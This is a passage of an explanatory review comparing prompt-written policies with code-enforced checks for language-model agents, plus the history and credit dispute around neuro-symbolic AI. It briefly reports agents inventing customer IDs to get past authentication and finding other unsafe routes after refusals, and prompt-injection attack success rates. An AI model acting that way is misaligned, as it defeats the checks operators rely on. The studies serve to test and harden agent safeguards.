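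Other developers use formal-sounding names for similar methods. *A2AS* (2025), a security framework for agents, has a module for "codified policies" that places sentences such as "This read-only app must not modify or send emails" in the prompt. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this approach "Pretty Please enforcement". A mail system could enforce that rule by giving the agent an account without permission to send.

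### A prompt that asks for evidence

Elkoussy and Perez tested whether stronger instructions could make agents rely on what they had read rather than what they remembered. They wrote 160 questions about 16 public code repositories. Each question asked which file defines a particular function or class. The agents could list directories and open files. Three models answered every question twice under each of two prompts, for 1,917 valid runs.

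The default prompt already instructed the agent to read the code and not to rely on memory. The strict prompt added that the agent could name only things it had seen in files it had opened. If it couldn't find the answer, it had to reply "I don't know" and say that the answer was not in the source it had read.

A program then tested whether each answer was grounded. Let ent(*a*) be the set of file paths, function names and other identifiers in the answer *a*, and let out(*τ*) be the set that appeared in files the agent opened during the run *τ*. The answer is grounded if

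$$\forall e\in\text{ent}(a):\; e\in\text{out}(\tau)$$

meaning that everything the answer names also appeared in an opened file. An answer of "I don't know" names nothing, so there is nothing that can fail the test. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true, just as it is true that every passenger on an empty plane has a ticket.

| Model and prompt | Correct, grounded | Not correct, grounded | Correct, ungrounded | Not correct, ungrounded |
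|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, default | 3.4% | 48.4% | 7.5% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, strict | 4.1% | 50.6% | 3.8% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, default | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, strict | 0.3% | 3.4% | 59.4% | 36.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B, default | 0.0% | 1.6% | 48.8% | 49.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B, strict | 3.4% | 9.7% | 44.7% | 42.2% |

For the two larger models, most of the newly grounded runs were refusals. With the strict prompt, Qwen3.5-397B had about 12 grounded runs out of 320, and 11 of them were refusals. Gemma had about 42, of which 30 were refusals. Every question had an answer in the repository, so each refusal meant that the agent had failed to find it. (A refusal is still better than a confident wrong path.)

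The strict prompt clearly helped one model, Qwen3.5-397B, which opened about seven more files per run and answered correctly ten percentage points more often. The other two models became slightly less accurate.

The test is also too strict on long answers. In one run, 53 of the 76 names in the answer had appeared in opened files, but the test classed the whole answer as ungrounded because of the other 23. A path that the agent had seen only in a directory listing didn't count as grounded. Many of the "correct, ungrounded" answers may therefore have rested partly on evidence. Elkoussy and Perez suspect that the models were recalling the code from training, but with the default prompt the agents answered 52% of questions correctly on the least popular repositories and only 24% on the most popular. Recall should produce the opposite pattern, unless the popular repositories were so much larger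 that they were harder to search.

The smallest model's results show another gap in the test. About half of its answers were grounded but incorrect, often because it named a file it had opened but that didn't contain the definition. For this task, the harness could open the file named in the answer and look for the definition. That check would reject most wrong paths and count "I don't know" as unanswered.

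### One rule in four wordings

Developers of coding agents usually put their rules in a text file that the agent reads at the start of each session. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to such files for 86 programming tasks. The agent had to put the comment "# @tracked" directly below the first line of every Python function it added or changed. They worded the rule in four ways: a direct instruction, an instruction with a reason, a condition ("If you add or modify...") and a prohibition ("Never add or modify..."). A session passed only if every relevant function had the comment.

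| Model | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The best combination of model and wording still failed in more than a fifth of sessions, although following the rule requires no judgement. The program that scored the sessions could instead run before the agent finishes and return any function that lacks the required comment to the agent.

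Each style had only one wording, so the wording itself may explain some of the differences. But the weak results for conditional instructions matter because most business policies are conditional. An airline can't easily reword "refund the fare if the airline cancelled the flight" as an unconditional instruction. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found a sharp split between instructions that coding agents in real projects follow consistently and ones they almost never follow.

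Long lists of rules make full compliance much less likely. In another of Eliav's experiments, models wrote a short essay while following between 10 and 160 simple rules, such as words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 24% with 40 and none with 80. If it had followed each rule as reliably with 80 rules as with 40, and the rules were independent, about 6% of the essays with 80 rules would have been perfect. With 80 rules, all five models followed every rule in few or none of their essays, whatever the format. A customer-service policy is less demanding, because only a few of its rules apply to any one request.

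### The same policy as text and as code

The closest comparisons between rules written as text and rules enforced by code keep the written policy in the prompt and add a code check. Yu and colleagues repeated their airline test with Llama-3.3-70B. With the policy only in the prompt, 359 of the agent's 413 database changes (87%) broke a rule. With the checks added, 2 of 28 did (7%). Permitted changes also fell, from 54 to 26, even though task success rose.

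Rules in the prompt can also make an agent too cautious. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) compares such rules with a software-enforced checkpoint on seven models. With the rules only in the prompt, usability scores ranged from 4.2% for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 83.3% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A developer who switches models would have to test the prompt again.

Rules in a prompt can also interfere with the task. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with and without a rules file. None produced any of the kinds of bug the study looked for in either case, so the file had nothing to prevent. But Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, passed 99.0% of hidden tests without the file and 67.7% with it. One rule required agents to add idempotency keys, which stop a repeated request from taking effect twice, while another required them to do exactly what the task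 specified. The other three agents gave priority to the task.

A faulty check can also interfere with the task, but it does so in the same way whichever model is running. The effect of two conflicting sentences in a prompt may disappear or return when the model changes.

### Where a prompt is the better choice

Rules about tone, such as being patient with a passenger who is ill, belong in the prompt because software can't test them. Yu and colleagues' checks apply only to tool calls, so they don't cover rules about what an agent may say.

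Vague terms are often useful because they leave room for judgement. Suppose the policy allows a voucher when a delay causes "serious inconvenience". A check would need a fixed definition, such as a delay of four hours, which would exclude someone who missed a funeral because of a two-hour delay but include someone who was happy to wait. A language model can consider the passenger's account. The airline can still have the harness cap the voucher at \$150 and allow only one per booking, so that a poor decision costs little.

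*TellOnce* (2026), a system that turns users' corrections into lasting rules for coding agents, sorts the rules by how they can be checked. Code can check simple rules that have no exceptions, while a language model examines the evidence for rules that need interpretation. If the system can't validate a reliable check for a clear rule, the rule stays in the prompt as guidance. If a rule's meaning is ambiguous, the system neither shows it to the agent nor checks it. Before activating a check, the system tests it on examples where the rule is followed, broken or doesn't apply.

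A prompt is also the natural place for knowledge that the model lacks, such as a company's targets, the names of its approvers or the meaning of an internal code. A check can reject an answer that uses the wrong target, but the agent still needs to know the right one. Tuan and Sanyal suggest adding only what the model is unlikely to know already. Ordinary sentences are a reasonable first choice for short reference material like this. A formal ontology is worth the extra work mainly if software will also use it to check what the agent does.

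## Do the gains shrink as models improve, and what do they cost?

Symbolic components take work to build, so their value depends on what they add to the model an agent already has. One prediction is that they will add less as models improve, since an agent that never misreads a date has little use for a function that compares dates. The opposing prediction is that exact checks will remain valuable however good models get, because even an excellent model makes occasional mistakes, and an enforced check prevents every mistake it covers.

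So far, the evidence mostly supports the first prediction for ordinary task success and the second for rare errors and deliberate attacks. Running a check adds almost no overhead. The bigger drawbacks are the work of writing the rules and the legitimate requests that wrong rules block.

### The same component with weaker and stronger models

Several studies each tested one symbolic component with more than one model, keeping the tasks and rules the same. The gains below are in percentage points, except for the compliance score, which runs from 0 to 1.

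| Study and measure | Weaker model | Gain | Stronger model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, airline tasks completed | GPT-4o | 12 | GPT-5 | 2 |
| Reddy and colleagues, airline tasks completed | GPT-4o mini | 12.4 | GPT-5.2 | 10.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues, correct predictions in PlanCraft | Llama, 1 billion parameters | 7.2 | Qwen3, 4 billion | −1.7 |
| Elkoussy and Perez, compliance score | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.27 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.09 |
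| Elkoussy and Perez, compliance score | Gemma-4-26B | 0.10 | Gemma-4-31B | 0.17 |
| Sankar and colleagues, customer-service tasks completed | Qwen3.5-0.8B | −3.6 | Qwen3.8-27B | −6.5 |

The gain shrinks as models improve in four of the six rows, though only slightly in Reddy and colleagues' study. With Gemma, it grows. In the Qwen experiment, the smallest and largest models showed no gain, and of the three in between, only the 2-billion-parameter model completed more tasks with checks. Chance could explain much of the difference in gain between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

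The gains shrink partly because a stronger model has fewer failures left to fix. Hong and colleagues' checks removed about 19% of GPT-4o's failures and 6% of GPT-5's. Reddy and colleagues' checks removed about 18% of GPT-4o mini's failures but 27% of GPT-5.2's, though the GPT-5.2 figure comes from a comparison run only once. A stronger agent may be better at finishing the task once it learns from a refusal what went wrong.

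For the best models, checks may improve compliance without changing task success. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reports this result for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in conversations where the agent tried to break an enforced rule.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) suggests that a check may have little left to fix. It has 555 tasks in software for managing customer records, and 165 of them forbid certain actions or changes. Over sixteen runs, agents respected every prohibition in 91.2% of trials on those 165 tasks. They failed mostly because they left work undone. Even if blocking the violations had turned all 232 offending trials into successes, the overall success rate would have risen by only 2.6 percentage points.

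### Training that larger models have replaced

Stein, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models*, looked at an older neuro-symbolic design in which a network turns an image or a passage into symbols and a program reasons over them. Developers traditionally train the network for one task, using only the program's final answers to correct it. Stein and colleagues kept the program but replaced the trained network with a general model that received only a prompt.

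Small general models did worse than Scallop, a system that trains its neural network in the traditional way. The largest models overtook it on questions about family relationships and pictures of simple objects. They narrowed the gap but still did worse at adding five handwritten digits and identifying plants from photographs of leaves.

Scallop's lead on leaves came partly from naming the right species after describing the leaf wrongly. Its training rewards only the right species, so the network can learn to report features that aren't visible, as long as they lead the program to the right name. Stein and colleagues hired ten people to look at leaves that Scallop had identified correctly and Gemini had not. These reviewers disagreed with Scallop's description of the leaf's edge 59% of the time and of its shape 60% of the time.

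Larger models made the special training less useful, but the program's exact computation still helped. Gemini 2.0 Flash was less accurate on long chains of family relationships when it reasoned in text, but its accuracy stayed high with the program. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash is an old model, and current reasoning models can follow much longer chains without help.

### Did models ever need help with school maths?

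In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned grade-school word problems into templates so they could change the names and numbers. When they added irrelevant facts to some problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. They took results like this as evidence that models match patterns rather than reason. On that view, a model would need outside help even with simple problems.

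*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a March 2026 re-run with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the original problems with irrelevant facts, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. On the 945 usable problems, accuracy fell about as far as in the original paper.

GPT-5.5 then checked whether each added fact was irrelevant, and accepted only 117 problems. The question in one rejected problem was how many points a basketball player scored, and the added fact was that a review had changed three of his baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers. A sensible reader might subtract three points. On the 117 accepted problems, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

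The post concludes that the 2024 findings no longer describe leading models. But the re-run included the same version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024, and it too had no clear drop on the accepted problems, which later progress can't explain. More likely, ambiguous questions had exaggerated the original effect. The re-run therefore weakens the old evidence that models needed help, but provides little evidence about whether they have stopped needing it. With only 117 problems, it could also have missed a drop of a few points. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz Rodríguez (2026) separately re-examine the benchmark's statistics in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*.

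A newer model leaves little room for improvement on the ordinary templates. *Agent Behavior as Code* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 97.3% of them, and 98.3% when it wrote and reused programs. The same method made a far larger difference to a customer-service agent.

### Rare errors and deliberate attacks

Models that score near 100% on a benchmark can still differ greatly in reliability. Suppose one model fails once in 10,000 requests and another once in 100,000. On a test of 1,000 questions, each will most likely get a perfect score. Over a million requests, the first will make about 100 mistakes and the second about ten. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* estimated the rates of such rare failures on school-maths templates by searching for the inputs most likely to cause errors. Models with indistinguishable accuracy on standard benchmarks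 differed substantially in reliability, and a small share of inputs caused most of the failures. An airline therefore can't tell from an average score whether a particular kind of booking will regularly go wrong.

Failures also become more common when someone tries to cause them. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 in conversations that risked leading it to break a policy. Without the policy in its prompt, the agent made a forbidden call in over 98% of them. With the policy, it still did so in about 15% of conversations in one set and 13% in another, so a check that enforced the same rules would still have had many calls to block.

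Sankar and colleagues tested their checks on DTap, a set of prompt-injection attacks, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a model reads. The harness let each agent read the customer's records and public data but not change anything. The table shows ordinary tasks and the attacks that came directly through the user's message.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with checks | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with checks |
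|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 46.7%, 3.3% | 20.2%, 10.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 53.1%, 3.4% | 31.9%, 11.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.6%, 7.5% | 59.8%, 11.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 74.4%, 11.0% | 67.4%, 12.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 40.3%, 3.7% | 74.9%, 18.1% |

The attack worked more often on more capable models in the range from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, probably because a weak agent fails to carry out an attacker's request just as it fails to carry out a customer's. The checks therefore helped more as models became more capable over this range. They helped less with the largest model, which comes from a later release.

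The read-only rule also did more harm with stronger models. It lowered success on ordinary tasks by 10 points for the smallest model and 57 points for the largest, because the largest completed many more of those tasks without the rule. Success stayed the same in the telecoms part of the test, where ordinary tasks required no changes. A blunt restriction that seems harmless with a weak model can therefore block many ordinary tasks after an upgrade.

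### A format that switches off the tools

Companies often require an agent's reply in JSON, a standard text format for data, so other software can read it. Earlier work called the accuracy models lose when they must also follow a format a "constraint tax". *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) reports a more drastic effect in a working business agent.

In one experiment, seven models received tasks that required outside information, such as checking whether a company was legitimate. With no required format, all seven called a tool in every run. When the server enforced a JSON format, the six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, never called a tool, while GPT-5.4-mini still called one every time. Each model had only five runs per condition, but a change from every run to none is hard to attribute to chance.

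Li and colleagues traced the cause to the software that enforces the format. Let *p(t)* be the probability that the model assigns to the next token *t*, and let *V* be the set of tokens that the format allows at that point. The software changes the probability to

$$p'(t)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p(t)}{\sum_{u\in V}p(u)} & \text{if } t\in V\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The Qwen models begin a tool call with an opening angle bracket. The JSON format didn't allow that character at any of the stages Li and colleagues inspected, so the probability of a tool call was zero, however likely the model would otherwise have been to make one. Enforced checks are useful because they can rule out an action entirely, but here the format accidentally ruled out one the agent needed.

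Better models wouldn't solve this problem. It affected models with 20 to 397 billion parameters, and it persisted both after further training on 6,000 examples and when the developer's settings required a tool call. GPT-5.4-mini was unaffected, probably because of how OpenAI's servers handle the two features rather than because the model is more capable. The failure is easy to miss because the output has the right format. For example, one model filled in a field about a buyer with "Simulated Web Search Results".

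The remedy is to let the model call its tools first, then ask it to put the results into the required format. This restored tool calls in every run, but it needs an extra call to the model and sends much of the text twice.

### Accuracy and yield

Some reliability methods make a system look more accurate by having it answer less often. In November 2026, InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* compared six layers that developers add to systems for extracting records from text. Two of these were voting, in which the model answers several times and the system compares the results, and self-correction, in which the model reviews its own answer. Both identified doubtful records and withheld them, but neither recovered lost accuracy. InfoQ therefore recommends tracking yield, or how much usable output the system delivers, as well as accuracy.

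Suppose a model extracts 1,000 invoices and gets 850 right. Voting withholds 150 of them, 100 wrong and 50 right. Alternatively, the system could look up each supplier's number in the company's database instead of letting the model generate it, which corrects 60 invoices. If yield is the share of all invoices that come out correct, the results are:

| System | Invoices released | Correct | Accuracy | Yield |
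|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1,000 | 850 | 85% | 85% |
| With voting | 850 | 800 | 94% | 80% |
| With a database lookup | 1,000 | 910 | 91% | 91% |

Voting gives the highest accuracy and the lowest yield, and someone still has to process the 150 withheld invoices. The extra work may be worthwhile if a wrong payment is costly. The lookup improves both accuracy and yield because it supplies the right value. InfoQ likewise found that replacing generation with deterministic lookups, which return the same result every time, did more for reliability. But no later layer can restore information the model failed to extract.

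Enforced checks on actions have a similar limitation. A survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), describes a "verifier tax" in tests on τ-bench. Enforcement stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. Some agents invented customer IDs to get past authentication, and others found a different unsafe route after a refusal. Such low completion rates aren't inevitable, since the airline agents in the studies by Hong and colleagues and Reddy and colleagues did far better with checks.

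### Writing the rules

A simple rule check takes negligible computing time. With 32 agents running at once, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* measured a median delay of 0.72 milliseconds per check, including communication with the server. A call to a language model usually takes seconds.

Writing the rules takes far more effort, although language models now do much of the drafting. Sankar and colleagues' τ²-bench policies have 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean, about 13 lines per rule. For DTap, the team also needed reviewed descriptions of what each of 199 tools reads or changes. A model compiled 16 airline rules for Zhang and colleagues in a single call, and the rules passed 32 of 33 hand-written tests. Much of the labour moved from writing rules to checking them, since someone had to write those tests and check a reference set of rules by hand.

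Specialist knowledge is harder to automate. Hong and colleagues judged 34 rules for a medical-records assistant enforceable, but left out ten because a medical expert would have had to list details such as the right dosage units for each drug. Deciding which rules to have is also difficult. Their automated hazard analysis produced 5,138 possible requirements for the same assistant, too many for the team to review, so they sampled 4%.

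This work also recurs. When the airline changes its refund policy, someone has to update the rule, test it against past conversations and keep the agent's prompt consistent with it. A new booking tool needs its own checks, or the agent may be able to use it to bypass the existing ones.

As models improve and attempt fewer violations, errors in the rules matter more relative to the violations the rules prevent. Suppose that, per 1,000 requests, an airline's check stops 20 violations that would cost \$200 each and wrongly blocks 10 legitimate requests, which costs \$50 each. The check saves \$4,000 and loses \$500. If a better model attempts only two violations per 1,000 requests, the check saves \$400 but still loses \$500, because the faulty rule blocks the same legitimate requests whichever model is used. The airline should then repair the rule or drop it. But if a single violation could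 expose a patient database, a check would be worthwhile even if the model almost never attempted one.

Reddy and colleagues' baggage check would not be worth using with any model because it was nearly always wrong. Their cancellation check made no errors, so there is little downside to keeping it even if a future model rarely triggers it.

### When a program makes the agent cheaper

Symbolic components can also reduce costs by replacing calls to the model. In Qi and colleagues' system, ABCAgent, the language model writes a program that runs the agent and can call the model for steps that need judgement. When a similar task arrives, the system puts the new values into the existing program instead of working through every step again with the model, as an ordinary agent would. It rewrites the program only if that fails.

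Qi and colleagues compared ABCAgent with ordinary agents running on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A cost ratio above 1 means ABCAgent was cheaper.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | ABCAgent | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic, school maths | 97.3% | 98.3% | 7.0 |
| τ²-bench telecoms, pass^4 | 47.4% | 71.9% | 12.9 |
| τ²-bench airline, pass^4 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 5.7 |
| GAIA, research questions | 76.4% | 72.7% | 0.9 |
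| Variations on GAIA questions | 59.5% | 57.1% | 1.2 |
| WorkArena, one-off office tasks | 84.9% | 62.4% | 0.4 |

ABCAgent's savings come from reusing programs. GSM-Symbolic has 50 versions of each of 100 problems, so ABCAgent solved 92.6% of the versions by putting new values into an existing program. When it had to write a program for every problem, it cost slightly more than the ordinary agent. On WorkArena, where each task was different, it cost about 2.4 times as much. It also completed fewer tasks there, mostly because its programs left the browser on a page that the scoring software didn't read.

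If *F* is the cost of writing the program, and *c*ₐ and *c*ₚ are the costs of one run with the ordinary agent and with the program, the program pays for itself after

$$n^*=\frac{F}{c_a-c_p}$$

runs. For one pass through the telecoms tasks, the program cost about a thirteenth as much as the ordinary agent, and Qi and colleagues put the break-even point at 1.44 passes. Writing it therefore cost as much as about 1.3 passes with the ordinary agent. Over ten passes, the total saving would be nearly fivefold, well below the thirteenfold saving per pass. The airline program took 2.36 passes to pay for itself.

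The telecoms agent also became much more consistent, but its program was only part of the reason. ABCAgent wrote the program from transcripts of earlier conversations, which the ordinary agent in the main comparison didn't have. In a separate test of ordinary success, the agent completed 60.3% of tasks without transcripts, 67.1% with the transcripts in its prompt, and 78.9% when ABCAgent turned them into a program. The transcripts alone account for over a third of the gain. Qi and colleagues used only one model, so they can't show whether a stronger one would benefit as much.

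A reusable program can also repeat a mistake on every record. ABCAgent therefore tests each new program on variations of the task and rejects it if the output doesn't change as it should. When Qi and colleagues removed this test for a set of office tasks that required updating many records, the programs wrote none of the records correctly, and one ignored the individual records.

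## How much of what is called new is new?

Most of the symbolic methods that developers now attach to language-model agents date from the 1960s to the 1990s. Language models have made these methods much easier to use, because people can state requests in ordinary words and have a model draft the formal rules. That is a real advance, but papers and posts often claim more than that.

### Older versions of the same ideas

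Translate-then-solve descends from semantic parsing, which turns a sentence into a query that a computer can run. In the early 1970s, William Woods and colleagues built LUNAR, which translated geologists' English questions about the chemistry of moon rocks into formal queries and ran them on a database. In a 1971 demonstration, it handled 78% of the geologists' requests without error. Woods's team wrote the grammar by hand, but in 1996 John Zelle and Raymond Mooney trained a parser on questions about US geography, each paired with the correct database query.

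Belle and Marcus call the use of language models for symbolic reasoning "an entirely new class of approaches". In the same paragraph they cite a 2017 system, which Belle helped build, that translated problems written in ordinary language into logic programs and solved them. Using a language model as the translator is new, but the 2017 system already separated translating a problem from solving it.

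Policies written as if-then rules go back to expert systems. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred such rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. It could show a doctor the rules behind its advice, much as a rule checker can now show an airline why it refused a refund.

The enforced check is at least as old. In 1969 Tony Hoare described programs by what must be true before a piece of code runs and what will be true afterwards. Bertrand Meyer built such preconditions into his programming language Eiffel in the 1980s and called the method "design by contract". In Eiffel, the rule against cancelling a flight already flown might look like this:

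```
cancel (b: BOOKING)
   require
      not_flown: not b.has_flown
```

With checking switched on, any attempt to cancel a flown flight raises an error before the cancellation starts.

Databases can reject the same change at a lower level. In 1975 Kapali Eswaran and Donald Chamberlin of IBM specified a subsystem to reject updates that broke an integrity constraint, such as a rule that no salary may be negative. The tools that Zhou and colleagues generated from a chemistry ontology reject invalid units in much the same way.

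The idea of a check that no program can avoid comes from computer security. James Anderson called it a reference monitor in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. In 2000 Fred Schneider showed that if a monitor can only watch a program and stop it, it cannot enforce a rule that something must eventually happen. This limit still applies to agents, which is why Elkoussy and Perez's harness couldn't force an agent to cite a source after a search.

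Shields extend monitors to systems that learn. Sankar and colleagues cite two papers from 2017 in which a monitor blocks or corrects an action that would break a formal safety rule.

Even the combination with large language models has a precedent. In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT, Ehud Karpas and colleagues proposed MRKL systems (pronounced "miracle"), in which a router sends each request to a suitable module, such as a language model, a calculator, a currency converter or a database. They called the design neuro-symbolic. A typical agent today differs mainly in that the language model does the routing itself, and does it again after every result.

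### What language models changed

LUNAR answered questions about moon rocks, and MYCIN required a doctor to answer its questions in set terms. Neither could have handled a passenger's message such as "Mum's in hospital, so Thursday's not happening". A language model can turn that message into a cancellation request with a booking reference and a reason, and the same model can do this for a bank or a clinic without a new grammar.

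Writing the rules also takes less work than it used to. Builders of expert systems spent so long extracting knowledge from specialists that they called this step the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. A model can now draft rules from a written policy in minutes. Yu and colleagues found structural defects in more than a third of the airline rules they extracted, so the drafts need careful checking, but correcting a draft is usually easier than writing the rules from scratch.

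In Meyer's method, a failed precondition means that the calling code contains a mistake, which a programmer must fix. When a check refuses a language model's action, the model can read the error message and try something else in the same conversation. A decades-old check can therefore have new effects, good or bad, so researchers have reason to test it again.

### Where claims go too far

Some papers give a known method a new name. Tuan and Sanyal list "ontology-constrained tool discovery" among the contributions of their work on the business platform FAOS. Each tool has a label such as "fintech.payments", and the software ranks tools by a weighted score:

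$$\text{score}=w_1\,\text{text}+w_2\,\text{domain}+w_3\,\text{capability}+w_4\,\text{role}$$

The text term measures how well the words match. The domain term is 1 if the tool's label matches the request exactly, 0.5 if the label is a broader category that includes it, and 0 otherwise. This is keyword search combined with category labels, which online shops have long used to rank products. It may work well, and Tuan and Sanyal report that it searches more than 600 tools in under a tenth of a second. But the ontology supplies only the categories, and the ranking involves no logical inference. Similarly, in VERAFI, the system for questions about company accounts, the stage called "neurosymbolic" only adds text to the prompt.

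A claim to be first can depend on a term that nobody else uses. Tuan and Sanyal report the "first empirical entropy signature" of the "inverse parametric knowledge effect", a term they coined for the pattern that added text helps most where a model knows least. Nobody else could have reported a signature of it under that name, but the pattern itself was already known. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues found that retrieved text helped models most with questions about obscure subjects and could mislead them about popular ones.

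The signature is also less informative than it sounds. Entropy here measures how widely the scores are spread, and it fell in 11 of 12 combinations of model and measure when the prompt included the ontology. Scores that bunch near the top have low entropy, so the fall may largely reflect the improvement in scores. Tuan and Sanyal attribute the one exception, Claude's accuracy on business metrics, to Claude's strong existing knowledge of industry benchmarks. But Claude's accuracy on that measure doubled with the ontology, and elsewhere in the paper they attribute the large gains on metrics to the rarity of such benchmarks in training data.

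People may also credit symbols with a gain that has another explanation. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025) writes that adding symbolic tools "dramatically improves performance" when discussing the results of xAI's model Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects. But xAI's labels for those runs list internet access as well as Python, and a model that can look up obscure facts will answer more questions even if it reasons no better. Crediting the Python interpreter would require a test without internet access.

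Extra attempts could also explain part of such gains. Marcus counts trying several solutions and combining the results as a technique borrowed from symbolic AI, so under his definition even a gain from retries would be evidence for symbolic methods. He also cites a large gain on a mathematics competition, where exact computation is a more plausible cause than extra attempts.

Finally, a conclusion can be much broader than the test behind it. Tuan and Sanyal conclude that a neurosymbolic design is "not merely beneficial but *necessary*" when a company in a regulated industry uses AI agents. To support this, they would have to show that agents built in other ways can't meet such a company's requirements. In their experiment, ordinary prose did about as well as the ontology, and correct citation of regulations, the measure closest to the claim, improved significantly for only one of three models.

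Tuan and Sanyal also argue that software can check answers against an ontology but not against prose. This is a good reason to build an ontology, but they haven't yet built the check. Their results support a narrower conclusion, that a model's answers better fit an organisation's figures and roles when the prompt describes them.

Sankar and colleagues make a much narrower claim for LeanGuard, their rule checker. After LeanGuard refuses a request, a separate search program can look for a similar one and prove that the policy permits it. They write: "To our knowledge, no existing agent guardrail produces proved repairs." A single earlier example would refute this. They say they ran the search only on saved conversations, so they can't tell whether the repairs would help an agent.

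### The dispute over credit

Marcus has argued since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* that neural networks need symbolic machinery, including operations on variables and explicit structured representations. Many leading researchers disagreed. Marcus recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a G7 audience in 2018 that recent progress came from data, "not from people putting programs inside". OpenAI gave its models a Python interpreter in 2023. In his 2025 post, Marcus says that this is exactly the step Hinton had called a mistake, and that systems with a code interpreter are neurosymbolic "by definition".

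Marcus went further after the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked in 2026. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he points to a 3,167-line component that he describes as largely "a big IF-THEN conditional", with 486 branch points. He writes that Claude Code as a whole is "better because it is neurosymbolic."

The leak shows that Claude Code's harness contains a lot of conventional code, but not how much that code contributes to performance. Marcus doesn't report the comparisons that could measure this, which are the same model in a much simpler harness and an older model in the same harness. Models have also improved greatly without tools. In Corrêa and colleagues' planning tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about twelve times as many tasks as GPT-4.1, with no planner or interpreter. Marcus suspects that companies train models on data generated by symbolic rules,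 which could have helped here, but that is a different claim from one about if-then statements in a harness.

Another of Marcus's examples, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, does include a direct comparison. In a Tufts University study, robots had to solve a small Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A system with a symbolic planner succeeded in 95% of attempts with three blocks, compared with 34% for the best purely neural system. With four blocks, which it hadn't seen before, it succeeded in 78% of attempts, while the neural systems failed. Marcus acknowledges that the hybrid was "purpose-built". The result is good evidence for using a planner on a known type of puzzle, but weaker evidence about general agents.

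Belle and Marcus (2026) make a more cautious case, calling neuro-symbolic AI "likely necessary for progress" but not sufficient. Their main reason is that reliable answers about objects require world models, which neuro-symbolic methods can provide. This argument works only if neural networks can't learn good enough world models on their own. Their evidence for that is largely that earlier models failed at puzzles and planning, from which they infer that a separate logical solver is "unavoidable". For planning, Corrêa and colleagues' results count against that inference.

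Critics of Marcus disagree with him for nearly opposite reasons. Some think adding symbolic components is a bad idea. Scientific American quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, saying that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Others accept symbolic tools but deny that they vindicate Marcus. In a Hacker News discussion of his 2025 post, *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, a pseudonymous commenter called the argument a surrender and wrote that if a Python interpreter is a win for Marcus's paradigm, "major AI companies have been 'winning' since 2022".

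The stronger version of this objection is about architecture. Marcus's book was about the machinery a mind needs to think, whereas in an agent that runs Python, an ordinary neural network still controls when the code runs and what is done with the result. Marcus partly agrees. In the 2025 post he writes that "we need far more integration than a mere bolt-on would provide", and that leaving language models at the core may be a mistake. Most current agents have a language model at the core.

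Much of the dispute depends on what counts as neurosymbolic. In their survey of work up to mid-2026, Mättas, Järv and Tammet include a system only if symbols with well-defined meanings "participate directly in learning or inference", and treat other tool use as "adjacent context". By that standard, AlphaGeometry would qualify because its language model and a symbolic deduction engine work together to find proofs, but a model that occasionally runs a script probably wouldn't.

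Marcus's usage also varies. His post on Claude Code lists AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as neurosymbolic. In their paper, he and Belle describe its design only as "very much in the spirit of" the approach, because its developers built geometric constraints into a neural network.

Under the broad definition, Marcus is right that leading AI products combine neural and symbolic parts, and Hinton's dismissal of "putting programs inside" looks mistaken. Under the narrow definition, most of those products are not what Marcus advocated. Whichever definition is used, only controlled comparisons can show how much of the recent improvement came from the symbolic parts.

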